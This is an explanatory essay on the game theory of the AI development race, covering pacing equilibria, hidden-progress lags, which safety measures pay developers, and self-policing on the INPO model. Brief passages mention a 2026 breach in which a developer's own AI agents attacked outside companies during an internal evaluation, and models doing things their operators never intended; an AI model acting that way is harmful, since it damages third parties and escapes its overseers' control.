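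It is uncertain how long the advantage of developing AGI first would last. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the argument for racing in the form of a prisoner's dilemma, then dispute its payoffs. They doubt that the first developer of AGI could completely dominate the others, and they argue that racing increases the risk of war and of losing control of AI. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a developer's own choices affect what its opponents do.

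### What evidence could change a developer's mind

In the worked example, a developer that puts the risk of racing alone at 10 per cent would voluntarily join a pause only if it raised its estimate above 20 per cent. A failure in its own systems is more likely to persuade it than one at a rival, which it can blame on the rival's carelessness. In July 2026, OpenAI had a security breach in which its own AI agents attacked outside companies. Axios reports that Sam Altman described the breach as the first he had felt "viscerally". He later said that the industry might have to pace development.

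Changing one developer's mind is not enough in a stag hunt, because each must also know that the others have changed theirs. *Why AGI is not like climate change* therefore finds hope in shared evidence, such as public demonstrations that powerful models do things their operators never intended. If such demonstrations convinced every developer that racing raises its own risk of losing control of what it builds, the reward for racing alone would shrink and the prisoner's dilemma would start to become a stag hunt.

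Good news about safety can have the opposite effect. Suppose two developers that put the risk at 25 per cent trust each other enough to pause, and each gets a payoff of 3. If better safety methods then reduce the risk to 10 per cent, racing becomes the dominant strategy and each gets 0.4. So a pause that rests only on fear may end once the risk falls somewhat, even though a race would still leave both developers worse off.

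If rivals regularly catch up within months, or can steal or copy the leading model, a developer has less reason to expect a lasting advantage from winning the race. Evidence that a second racer adds to the danger would make pausing attractive even to a developer that does not trust its rivals. Pausing can become the only equilibrium if a misaligned AI built by the loser could also cause a disaster, according to an author's reply about *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

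A developer's answer can also depend on the period it considers. In Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, each round on its own was a deadlock, and mutual safety was the better outcome only because risk built up over the whole race. Similarly, a company that judges each new model by the next quarter's revenue could conclude that it has nothing to gain from a joint pause, but it could reach a different conclusion if it added up the risk over several years.

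Executives' statements are weaker evidence of which game they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so." A player in a stag hunt would give that answer, but so might a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. The second player could say it while planning to race ahead once the others had stopped. A better test would be whether other companies slow down or try to get ahead when one company visibly stops in a way it cannot quickly reverse.

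## When would profit-seeking AI companies slow down without being forced?

When one AI company slows down, its rivals can slow down too or try to get ahead. A payoff table in which everyone chooses once leaves out these responses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which each company sees what the others are doing and can change speed at any moment. They ask when companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them.

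### Two firms and a safety threshold

Two firms develop AI, each at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its development so far. Safety research and better institutions raise the safety threshold, the highest level of capability that society can handle safely. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. A firm is pacing when its capability is at the threshold and it develops at speed g, which keeps it there.

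A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). The parameter α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β, which is smaller, measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. With α = 2 and β = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4 if its rival stands still, and by about 2.7 if its rival advances by the same amount. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing.

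Above the threshold, disasters arrive at a rate λ, called the hazard. With a hazard of 0.7, the chance of avoiding disaster for one unit of time is about 50 per cent. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. When it rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it by the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

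### Three levels of danger

Suppose that g = 0.5, r = 3 and both firms start level on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) = 0.5 without any risk. Each firm is then worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40,

measured in multiples of its starting rate of profit. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β = 1, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as discounting does. Each firm is then worth

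1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

The table also shows what a firm would get if the two chose different speeds and could never change them.

| Hazard | Race while the rival paces | Both pace | Both race | Pace while the rival races | Game if speeds were fixed for ever | Equilibrium when firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Only racing |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
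| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt | Only pacing |

The boundaries between the three regions are at hazards of 0.5 and 1.0.

The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β). Two firms that race move 0.5 faster than two that pace, so their profits grow faster by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, this extra growth outweighs the danger, and no threat can make the firms pace for ever. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, a firm that races is sure of a payoff of at least 0.43, because its rival can't go fast enough to add to the risk, and a slower rival only raises its profit. It therefore won't accept the 0.40 it would get from pacing. Both firms race, even though a disaster is then certain eventually, after 3.3 units of time on average.

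Fudenberg and Koh also prove that permanent racing by both firms is the only subgame-perfect outcome in this region if r + λ is large enough. With these values, r + λ would have to exceed 5, but it is 3.3, so outcomes other than permanent pacing or permanent racing remain possible.

The upper boundary for the hazard is (1 − g)α, which equals 1.0 when g = 0.5 and α = 2. This is the profit growth a firm gains by speeding up alone, while its rival isn't advancing faster to offset it. If the hazard is above 1.0, a firm that races past a pacing rival loses more than it gains even if the rival never reacts, so firms have reason to pace without any threat of retaliation.

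Always racing also stops being an equilibrium above this boundary. Suppose one firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, it gets a period without danger, which is worth more than the part of its lead that it gives up. But if the two firms are level, one that slows down alone removes no risk, because its rival advances the frontier anyway. "Only pacing" therefore means that a plan to race in every situation would fail in some of them. Two level firms could still be stuck racing if each were sure that the other would race whatever happened.

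### Why slowing down alone fails in the middle

Between the two boundaries, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but either outcome can be an equilibrium. Neither firm can choose between these equilibria on its own.

A leading firm can gain or lose by slowing down, depending on what its rival does after catching up. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard rises with distance and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. The leader slows to the threshold's speed, and the rival races until it catches up 0.2 units of time later. If both firms then move at the threshold's speed, the leader's payoff is about 0.37, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed down. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing too, the leader's payoff is 0.3396.

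A lone slowdown is more effective in other models. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of such an effect in an illustrative model of three companies. When all three race, each puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule requires all three to make the same cut, the risk falls to 6 per cent.

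In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can reward or punish another later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of a future race can keep both firms pacing. Under grim trigger, any departure from the threshold starts a permanent race. At a hazard of 0.7, a firm that speeds up gives up a future worth 0.40 for one worth 0.37. The threat is credible because, at any hazard below 1.0, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For a wider range of profit functions, Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms facing hazards up to the upper boundary can sustain permanent pacing if and only if neither would prefer a permanent race at any point.

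The firms can also sustain pacing without punishing anyone for past behaviour. In this version, a firm that is behind races to catch up, the leader waits if it gains more by waiting than by racing, and both pace once they are level. At a constant hazard of 0.7, a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is less than about 0.10, and otherwise races for ever. If the firms are level but already above the threshold, they pause only if they are less than about 0.035 above it, a gap that safety work would close within 0.07 units of time. If they are further above it, the lost growth and the danger during the wait outweigh the value of safety to them, so they race.

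The optimistic result has a serious limit, because even firms that would keep to a safe pace if they started there may refuse to slow to that pace once they are well past it.

### Faster safety work and lower risk have opposite effects

When the hazard is constant, both boundaries are proportional to 1 − g, the difference between racing speed and the speed of safety work. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Firms facing a hazard of 0.7 then move from the middle region to the region where only pacing survives. If g instead falls to 0.2, the boundaries rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and the same firms race.

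A lower hazard instead weakens restraint, as it can in a one-off choice between pausing and racing. If researchers cut the hazard above the threshold from 0.7 to 0.35 without raising the threshold any faster, two firms that had been pacing with no risk would race and face a hazard of 0.35 indefinitely. Safety work therefore supports restraint when it makes more capable AI safe sooner, but can undermine restraint when it only makes unsafe AI less dangerous.

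Patient firms are also more likely to pace, but only if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold. In that case, the greater dangers come later in a race, and patient firms give them more weight. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate affects how much each firm is worth but not where the boundaries are.

Fudenberg and Koh caution that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. This can happen if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance above the threshold, because the firms then rise above the threshold so slowly that the danger also builds slowly.

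### How much hidden progress can pacing survive?

Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, to allow for models that companies keep to themselves. A new model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after L units of time.

A firm that secretly starts racing gets ahead for L units of time before its rival reacts. After that both race, but the firm keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for as long as the race lasts. Let B(L) be the value of this deviation. Profits during the first L units of time depend on models already built, so the firm's choice doesn't affect them and they can be left out of the comparison.

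At a hazard of 0.7, the calculation has three steps.

1. While the rival is still pacing, the deviator's profit grows at the rate α − βg = 1.5. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard of 0.7, its value shrinks at the rate 2.2. This period contributes (1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2.
2. Once the rival races too, the value shrinks at the rate 2.7, but the lead raises the deviator's profit by a factor of e^(0.5L). This period contributes e^(0.5L) × e^(−2.7L)/2.7, which equals e^(−2.2L)/2.7.
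3. Adding the two gives B(L) = 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2L). Setting this equal to 0.40, the value of pacing, gives e^(−2.2L) = 0.648, so L is about 0.20.

If the lag is longer than that, a firm does better by cheating. With no lag, B is 0.37, the value of an ordinary race. As the lag grows, B approaches 0.45, the value of racing against a rival that never responds.

| Hazard | Value of an open race | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
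|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.33 or less | any |

The worked numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast in months. If one unit of time is ten years, firms discount profits at 30 per cent a year and face a hazard of 7 per cent a year, and the longest lag is about two years. If the unit is one year, the longest lag is about ten weeks, but the discount rate is an implausible 300 per cent a year.

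The table nevertheless shows that transparency matters when the hazard is at least 0.5 but below 1.0. Below that range, firms race even if they can see everything. Above it, pacing holds however long models stay hidden. Within it, a company can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, because its rival then no longer fears a secret race.

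Firms that assume hidden models are harmless underestimate the risk of cheating. OpenAI's July 2026 breach, for example, happened during an internal evaluation. If a secret model can cause a disaster before it earns anything, a firm has less to gain from building one early.

However, learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one example, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two willing firms can both stop at once in equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, they race for ever in every equilibrium. If it takes less than about 0.6,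 stopping first becomes worthwhile.

Fairly fast news about a rival's actions can make a slowdown less likely because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop. A firm loses little by carrying on until it knows that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. A firm can risk stopping first and rely on a willing rival to follow only if news arrives even faster. So monitoring that would help companies that mostly trust each other could hurt companies that don't, unless it is very fast.

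### What if there are more than two firms?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only two firms, and adding more could push the result either way. Suppose a third firm's progress hurts the others' profits as much as the second's does. With α = 2 and β = 1, the profits of three firms that race together don't grow, so the firms prefer pacing together at any hazard. By the same calculation as before, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.7 is about 0.37 instead of 0.20. More competitors make the threatened race less profitable, which helps deter cheating.

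Gan finds the opposite when companies compete for a prize and cannot punish each other. In that model, a company delays another month only if doing so reduces cumulative hazard, the total over the whole period, by enough. As the number of companies rises from two to three to four, the required reduction rises from 0.050 to 0.083 to 0.106, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. One reason is that each company counts only its own share of the danger, which shrinks as more companies join. If each new company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the companies may race less hard, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five companies.

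A newcomer that ignores the arrangement can overtake firms that slow down. How quickly it does so depends on how much it relies on their work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind can always move at full speed. If followers slow down when leaders do, leaders give up less by slowing down, and restraint is easier than in the model.

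### What if nobody knows the risk?

Both firms know the hazard and exactly where the safety threshold is. Here too, one optimistic firm is enough to prevent restraint. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 expects at least 0.43 from racing, so it won't slow down for a payoff of 0.40.

Shared uncertainty also favours racing, even when the average estimate stays the same. If both firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.2, the average is still 0.7, but racing is worth (0.455 + 0.313)/2 = 0.38 instead of 0.37, the same as if the hazard were known to be about 0.6. This is because firms keep their profits for a long time if the hazard turns out to be low, and that gain outweighs the loss if it turns out to be high. The longest sustainable lag would fall from about 0.20 to 0.10.

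Not knowing where the threshold is would hurt pacing more directly. Firms might unknowingly exceed it and be exposed to a disaster, or stay well below it and give up profit. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse either kind of uncertainty.

### What if companies could pay for safety?

In the model, money cannot speed up safety work, but in practice companies can move people and computing power into it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power, then shift it from capability research to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, while other research, such as safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

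Such a shift would slow the firms down and raise the safety threshold faster, both of which favour pacing. For instance, if g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.7 increases from 0.20 to 0.55. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety work helps, but they don't show that companies would pay for it.

Judging by their payoffs, whether firms would pay for faster safety work seems to depend on which equilibrium they are in. If g rose to 0.6, two firms that pace could safely move faster, and each would see its value rise from 0.40 to about 0.42. Each would have some reason to contribute, but also a reason to let the other pay. Two firms that race on a constant hazard would gain nothing, because their value doesn't depend on g. Companies may therefore be least willing to pay when they are racing.

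Devoting more computing power to safety can also lead companies to develop AI faster. In Gan's model, when every company's safety share rises from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing companies increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but if the companies also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

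### What if profits are not the only stake?

In the model, a disaster costs each firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses, though they don't work out how much easier.

In the worked example, at a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.035 more than pacing. Because a disaster would come late on average, a firm discounts any extra loss from it to about 9 per cent of its size. A firm would therefore prefer joint pacing if it counted a loss to the rest of the world of more than 0.035/0.09, or about 0.38. That is slightly less than the value of the firm, and the rest of the world would lose far more in a disaster. But the threat of lawsuits might not make a firm count that loss, because a disaster that ends its profits also leaves it little money to pay damages.

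Lesser harms that leave profits intact give these firms no reason to slow down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, while a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share.

Firms can even cooperate in taking risks. Fudenberg and Koh show that when profits from a firm's own progress grow faster than discounting and the hazard together reduce them (r + λ < α), both firms can do better than pacing in an equilibrium where they take turns racing while the other waits. The threat of a full race keeps each firm to its turn. The condition doesn't hold in the worked example, but the result shows that companies able to hold each other to an agreement might not choose the safest one.

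### What if one company can win for good?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises smoothly with its lead. A firm that is behind can keep earning, and can catch up if the leader slows down. No level of capability lets one firm shut the other out.

A decisive prize would make racing more attractive, and Gan's model gives an indication of how much. In the model, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning a large commercial prize, compared with one in three if all three are even. If being early no longer affects who wins, the companies' research share falls from 50 to 0.33 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent. If being early matters twice as much, the research share rises to its limit of 95 per cent and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their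 size, because Gan set the importance of being early to produce a 50 per cent research share with three companies.

A permanent victory would also weaken the threat of retaliation that sustains pacing in the middle region. The longest tolerable lag would then depend on how quickly a hidden lead becomes decisive. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the winner would dominate completely, a model with lasting but limited leads is more realistic. Fudenberg and Koh do not test what happens when victory is permanent, so their case for voluntary pacing applies only to companies that expect to keep competing after one of them pulls ahead.

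## Which safety measures pay for the developer that adopts them?

AI companies choose among many precautions, and some are worth adopting even if every rival ignores them. Whether a precaution is worth adopting depends on how much it earns or saves the developer, how much it costs, and how much business the developer loses to a rival that skips it. Models of an AI race usually leave out these differences because they give a company only one choice, how fast to go.

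Suppose two developers are considering three safety measures. If only one developer adopts a measure, it loses the business shown in the fourth column to its rival.

| Measure | Earns or saves the developer | Costs the developer | Business lost to a rival that skips it | Worth to outsiders | When it pays the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Always |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Only if the rival matches it |
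| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | Never |

A developer gains at least 1 by adopting Measure A, whatever its rival does. Measure B creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gains 2 if both adopt it, but if only one does, the adopter loses 2 and its rival gains 4. If customers distrusted the only company without the measure, so that the rival gained 1 instead of 4, it would be a stag hunt. Each developer loses 1 overall from Measure C, although outsiders gain 10.

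### Measures that pay whatever rivals do

Customers pay for reliability when they can recognise it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) points out that nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that the market rewards safety only if the company knows how safe its product is and customers can find out, either before they buy or from the harm the product does. AI meets these conditions only in part. A business soon notices if a coding assistant breaks its software, but it can't easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, and it has little reason to pay to find out.

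Some customers prefer fewer precautions. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that rivals sometimes use his company's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic researcher, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what certain customers send, but reversed the decision under commercial pressure.

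Security against theft benefits the developer more clearly, because a thief could offer the same model without paying to develop it. Copying is already a commercial concern. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused some Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. But the benefit to the developer does not justify every level of security. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report that says protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. One company's security also does not fully protect the public, since a state that fails to steal its model may steal a rival's.

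Safety can also attract staff. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024 largely out of a belief in its founding purpose, and left in 2026 partly because that belief had weakened. One researcher's story is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but a company competing for scarce talent has a reason to care about it. The advantage shrinks once rivals adopt the same practices.

Liability makes some precautions pay regardless of competition. If a $10 million precaution cuts the chance of a $2 billion court judgment by one percentage point, it saves the developer $20 million on average. Insurers can reward the same precaution earlier through lower premiums, but only if they can tell careful developers from careless ones, which is still difficult. For example, Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low.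 But the results don't establish that the risk is high.

The head of Meta argued that companies don't need a joint slowdown, citing pressure from customers and courts. Both do give developers reasons to be careful, but mainly about harms that customers can notice or victims can prove.

### Measures that pay only if rivals match them

How much a precaution sets a developer back can depend on its competitors, and delaying a release is the clearest example. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software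 flaws. The delay gave defenders time to prepare, but it could not limit access to the capability once other developers had it.

Anthropic bore this cost without a promise from its rivals, so companies do sometimes make such sacrifices alone, though it is harder to judge how freely they make them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions Amodei lists were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them.

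Thorough testing takes time and money. According to the American Conservative opinion piece *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A rival that spends the same money on computing power gains an advantage, unless customers or regulators also expect it to have an evaluator.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their safety policies depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

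In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its current filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. This division shows which measures one company thinks it can keep up even if its rivals don't, but not which measures earn it money.

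The policy also contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

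The second promise resembles conditional cooperation in a repeated game, but a single careless competitor can suspend it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identify another weakness. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with looser ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters when rivals copy each other, because two companies that each wait for the other to adopt stricter safeguards could wait forever, even if both would prefer the stricter level.

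### Measures that pay society but not the developer

AI systems can harm many people who never buy them. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to predict whether an accused person will reoffend. Bias in the software harms the accused, but the customer is the court. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for any victim to trace to one company. Future generations can't sue or take their business elsewhere. Because these harms fall mostly on others, a developer has too little reason to prevent them.

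Microsoft recognised this problem with facial recognition and asked for a law requiring companies to invest in reducing the risks. A company that wants to avoid the harm, or fears for its reputation, may find a safeguard worth its cost if every competitor must adopt it too. For a company that cares only about profit, the law has to create the incentive.

A harm can also be too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. A precaution that reduces the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves society $5 billion on average. It saves the company at most $0.5 billion, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. If the precaution costs $1 billion, the company will skip it, and a larger legal penalty would not change that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026)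 calls liability vital but not enough on its own, and Amodei takes the same view.

Now suppose there are five such companies, and a disaster at any one would ruin them all. If all five take the precaution, each avoids a 0.1-percentage-point risk of disaster from itself and from each of its four rivals. Avoiding each of these five risks is worth about $0.5 billion to a company, so it gets a benefit worth about $2.5 billion for $1 billion. A company would still lose money by adopting the precaution alone, but all five would gain by adopting it together.

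### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more likely to take precautions when it would benefit from everyone doing so. One is the company's trust that its rivals will cooperate. The other four each concern one of the payoffs in a two-player game.

For example, in the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a company should cooperate if it is more than 33 per cent sure that its rival will. The table shows how this threshold shifts when a measure changes one payoff by half a point.

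| Factor | Example of a measure | Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Let outsiders inspect safety work and publish what they find | Raises confidence itself | 33% |
| Shared upside | Develop safety tests and tools together | Both cooperate: 5 to 5.5 | 29% |
| Low exposure | Require the precaution of everyone who sells in a market | Cooperate alone: 0 to 0.5 | 20% |
| Low advantage | Make precautions cheaper, or fine those who skip them | Defect alone: 3 to 2.5 | 29% |
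| Shared downside | Show how failures would damage the whole industry | Both defect: 1 to 0.5 | 20% |

OpenAI's article uses the European Union's restrictions on lead in electronics as an example of low exposure. A manufacturer that switched to lead-free solder had no reason to fear losing European customers to a competitor that didn't, because that competitor could not sell there. The article's example of low advantage is USB connectors. A company that ignores the standard gains nothing, since its product won't fit most devices.

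In this example, reducing exposure lowers the threshold more than increasing the shared benefits does, because a company mainly worries about being the only one to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, greater trust has no effect until something else changes the payoffs, and Askell and colleagues note that it can backfire in games like chicken.

### The race to the top

Anthropic tries to spread precautions through competition instead of agreement, a strategy Amodei (2026) calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In this account, a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes other companies to match them, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

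His main example is recruiting. Many candidates have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects, less often, among customers and the media.

Recruiting can spread a safety practice even if the practice makes companies less profitable. Suppose the practice costs each company 1, and a company that adopts it alone gains talent worth 2 from its rival. Adopting it alone then brings a net gain of 1. If the rival already has the practice, adopting it costs 1, but not adopting it means losing 2. Each company therefore does better by adopting the practice whatever the other does, and both end up at −1 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither adopted it. For two profit-seeking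 companies this is a prisoner's dilemma, but the public benefits from their failure to cooperate, as customers do from a price war. A practice that costs more than 2 would not spread, so recruiting should spread cheap, visible practices more easily than long delays.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore driving two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can improve others' practices from second place. Amodei agrees that it can to some extent, but says the effect is weaker.

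Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its precedents on safety and transparency, but believes it has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier forward, giving Chinese developers better models to copy, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself. Zarkesh also says that a company that justifies its speed by claiming its rivals can't be trusted to lead has a reason to keep distrusting them. If so, the strategy undermines the trust a joint agreement would need.

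Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI made a similar case by listing nine actions by Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei answered that the computing deals were ordinary business, and listed nine costly decisions in favour of safety. Comparing the lists can't settle whether Anthropic has reduced risk overall, because that depends on how fast and how carefully its rivals would have moved without it.

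There is better evidence that rivals copied some of Anthropic's practices. Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, report that Anthropic was the first to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, many modelled on Anthropic's. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months, and that some companies have introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. Some later adopters may have been responding to governments instead, since California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks.

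A framework also demands much less of a company than a delay does, and companies can copy each other's weaker commitments as well as their stronger ones. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened a clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. OpenAI announced a similar clause six months later, though the timing does not prove imitation. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the new public risk reports that were part of those changes.

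### How nuclear plants came to police each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other American plants realised that one operator's accident could threaten all of them, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. "We sink or swim together", a nuclear executive told Claims Journal (2010) three decades later.

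INPO's inspectors visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, for five to six weeks at a time, according to an Oil & Gas Journal article written after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. Their reports are confidential, but company heads attend a closed session each year where INPO ranks them from best to worst, as Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

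Insurance gives operators a further reason to watch one another. Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability that, under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must contribute if the damages from a major accident at any plant exceed the private insurance. INPO membership is formally voluntary, but Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, says a plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without it.

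Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's attempt to regulate itself. They suggest that government support may help explain the difference, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can monitor INPO's programme and impose meaningful penalties.

AI developers have some of the same reasons as nuclear operators to police each other, since a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict laws down on all of them. But they compete much more fiercely. Oil & Gas Journal doubted that oil companies could simply copy INPO, because they have proprietary information to protect and their collective action raises more antitrust concerns than that of regulated utilities. Both problems apply to AI companies. INPO's inspection teams include staff from other plants, but OpenAI is unlikely to want Google engineers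 inspecting its training programme. A less serious accident at one AI company might even help its competitors, because its customers could switch to them.

AI companies also don't share the costs of one another's accidents, as nuclear operators do, and AI safety standards are less settled. An inspector who can't tell whether a model is dangerous has little basis for ranking its developer or pressing for a shutdown. A proposal in Lawfare would address the lack of enforcement with an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, whose binding rules would need government approval.

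Newcomers are a problem even for INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are resisting membership. A similar body for AI would also have to deal with foreign developers and with companies that release models for anyone to download. Their accidents could harm the body's members even if they were not subject to its inspections.

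## What happened when AI companies tried to slow down together in 2026?

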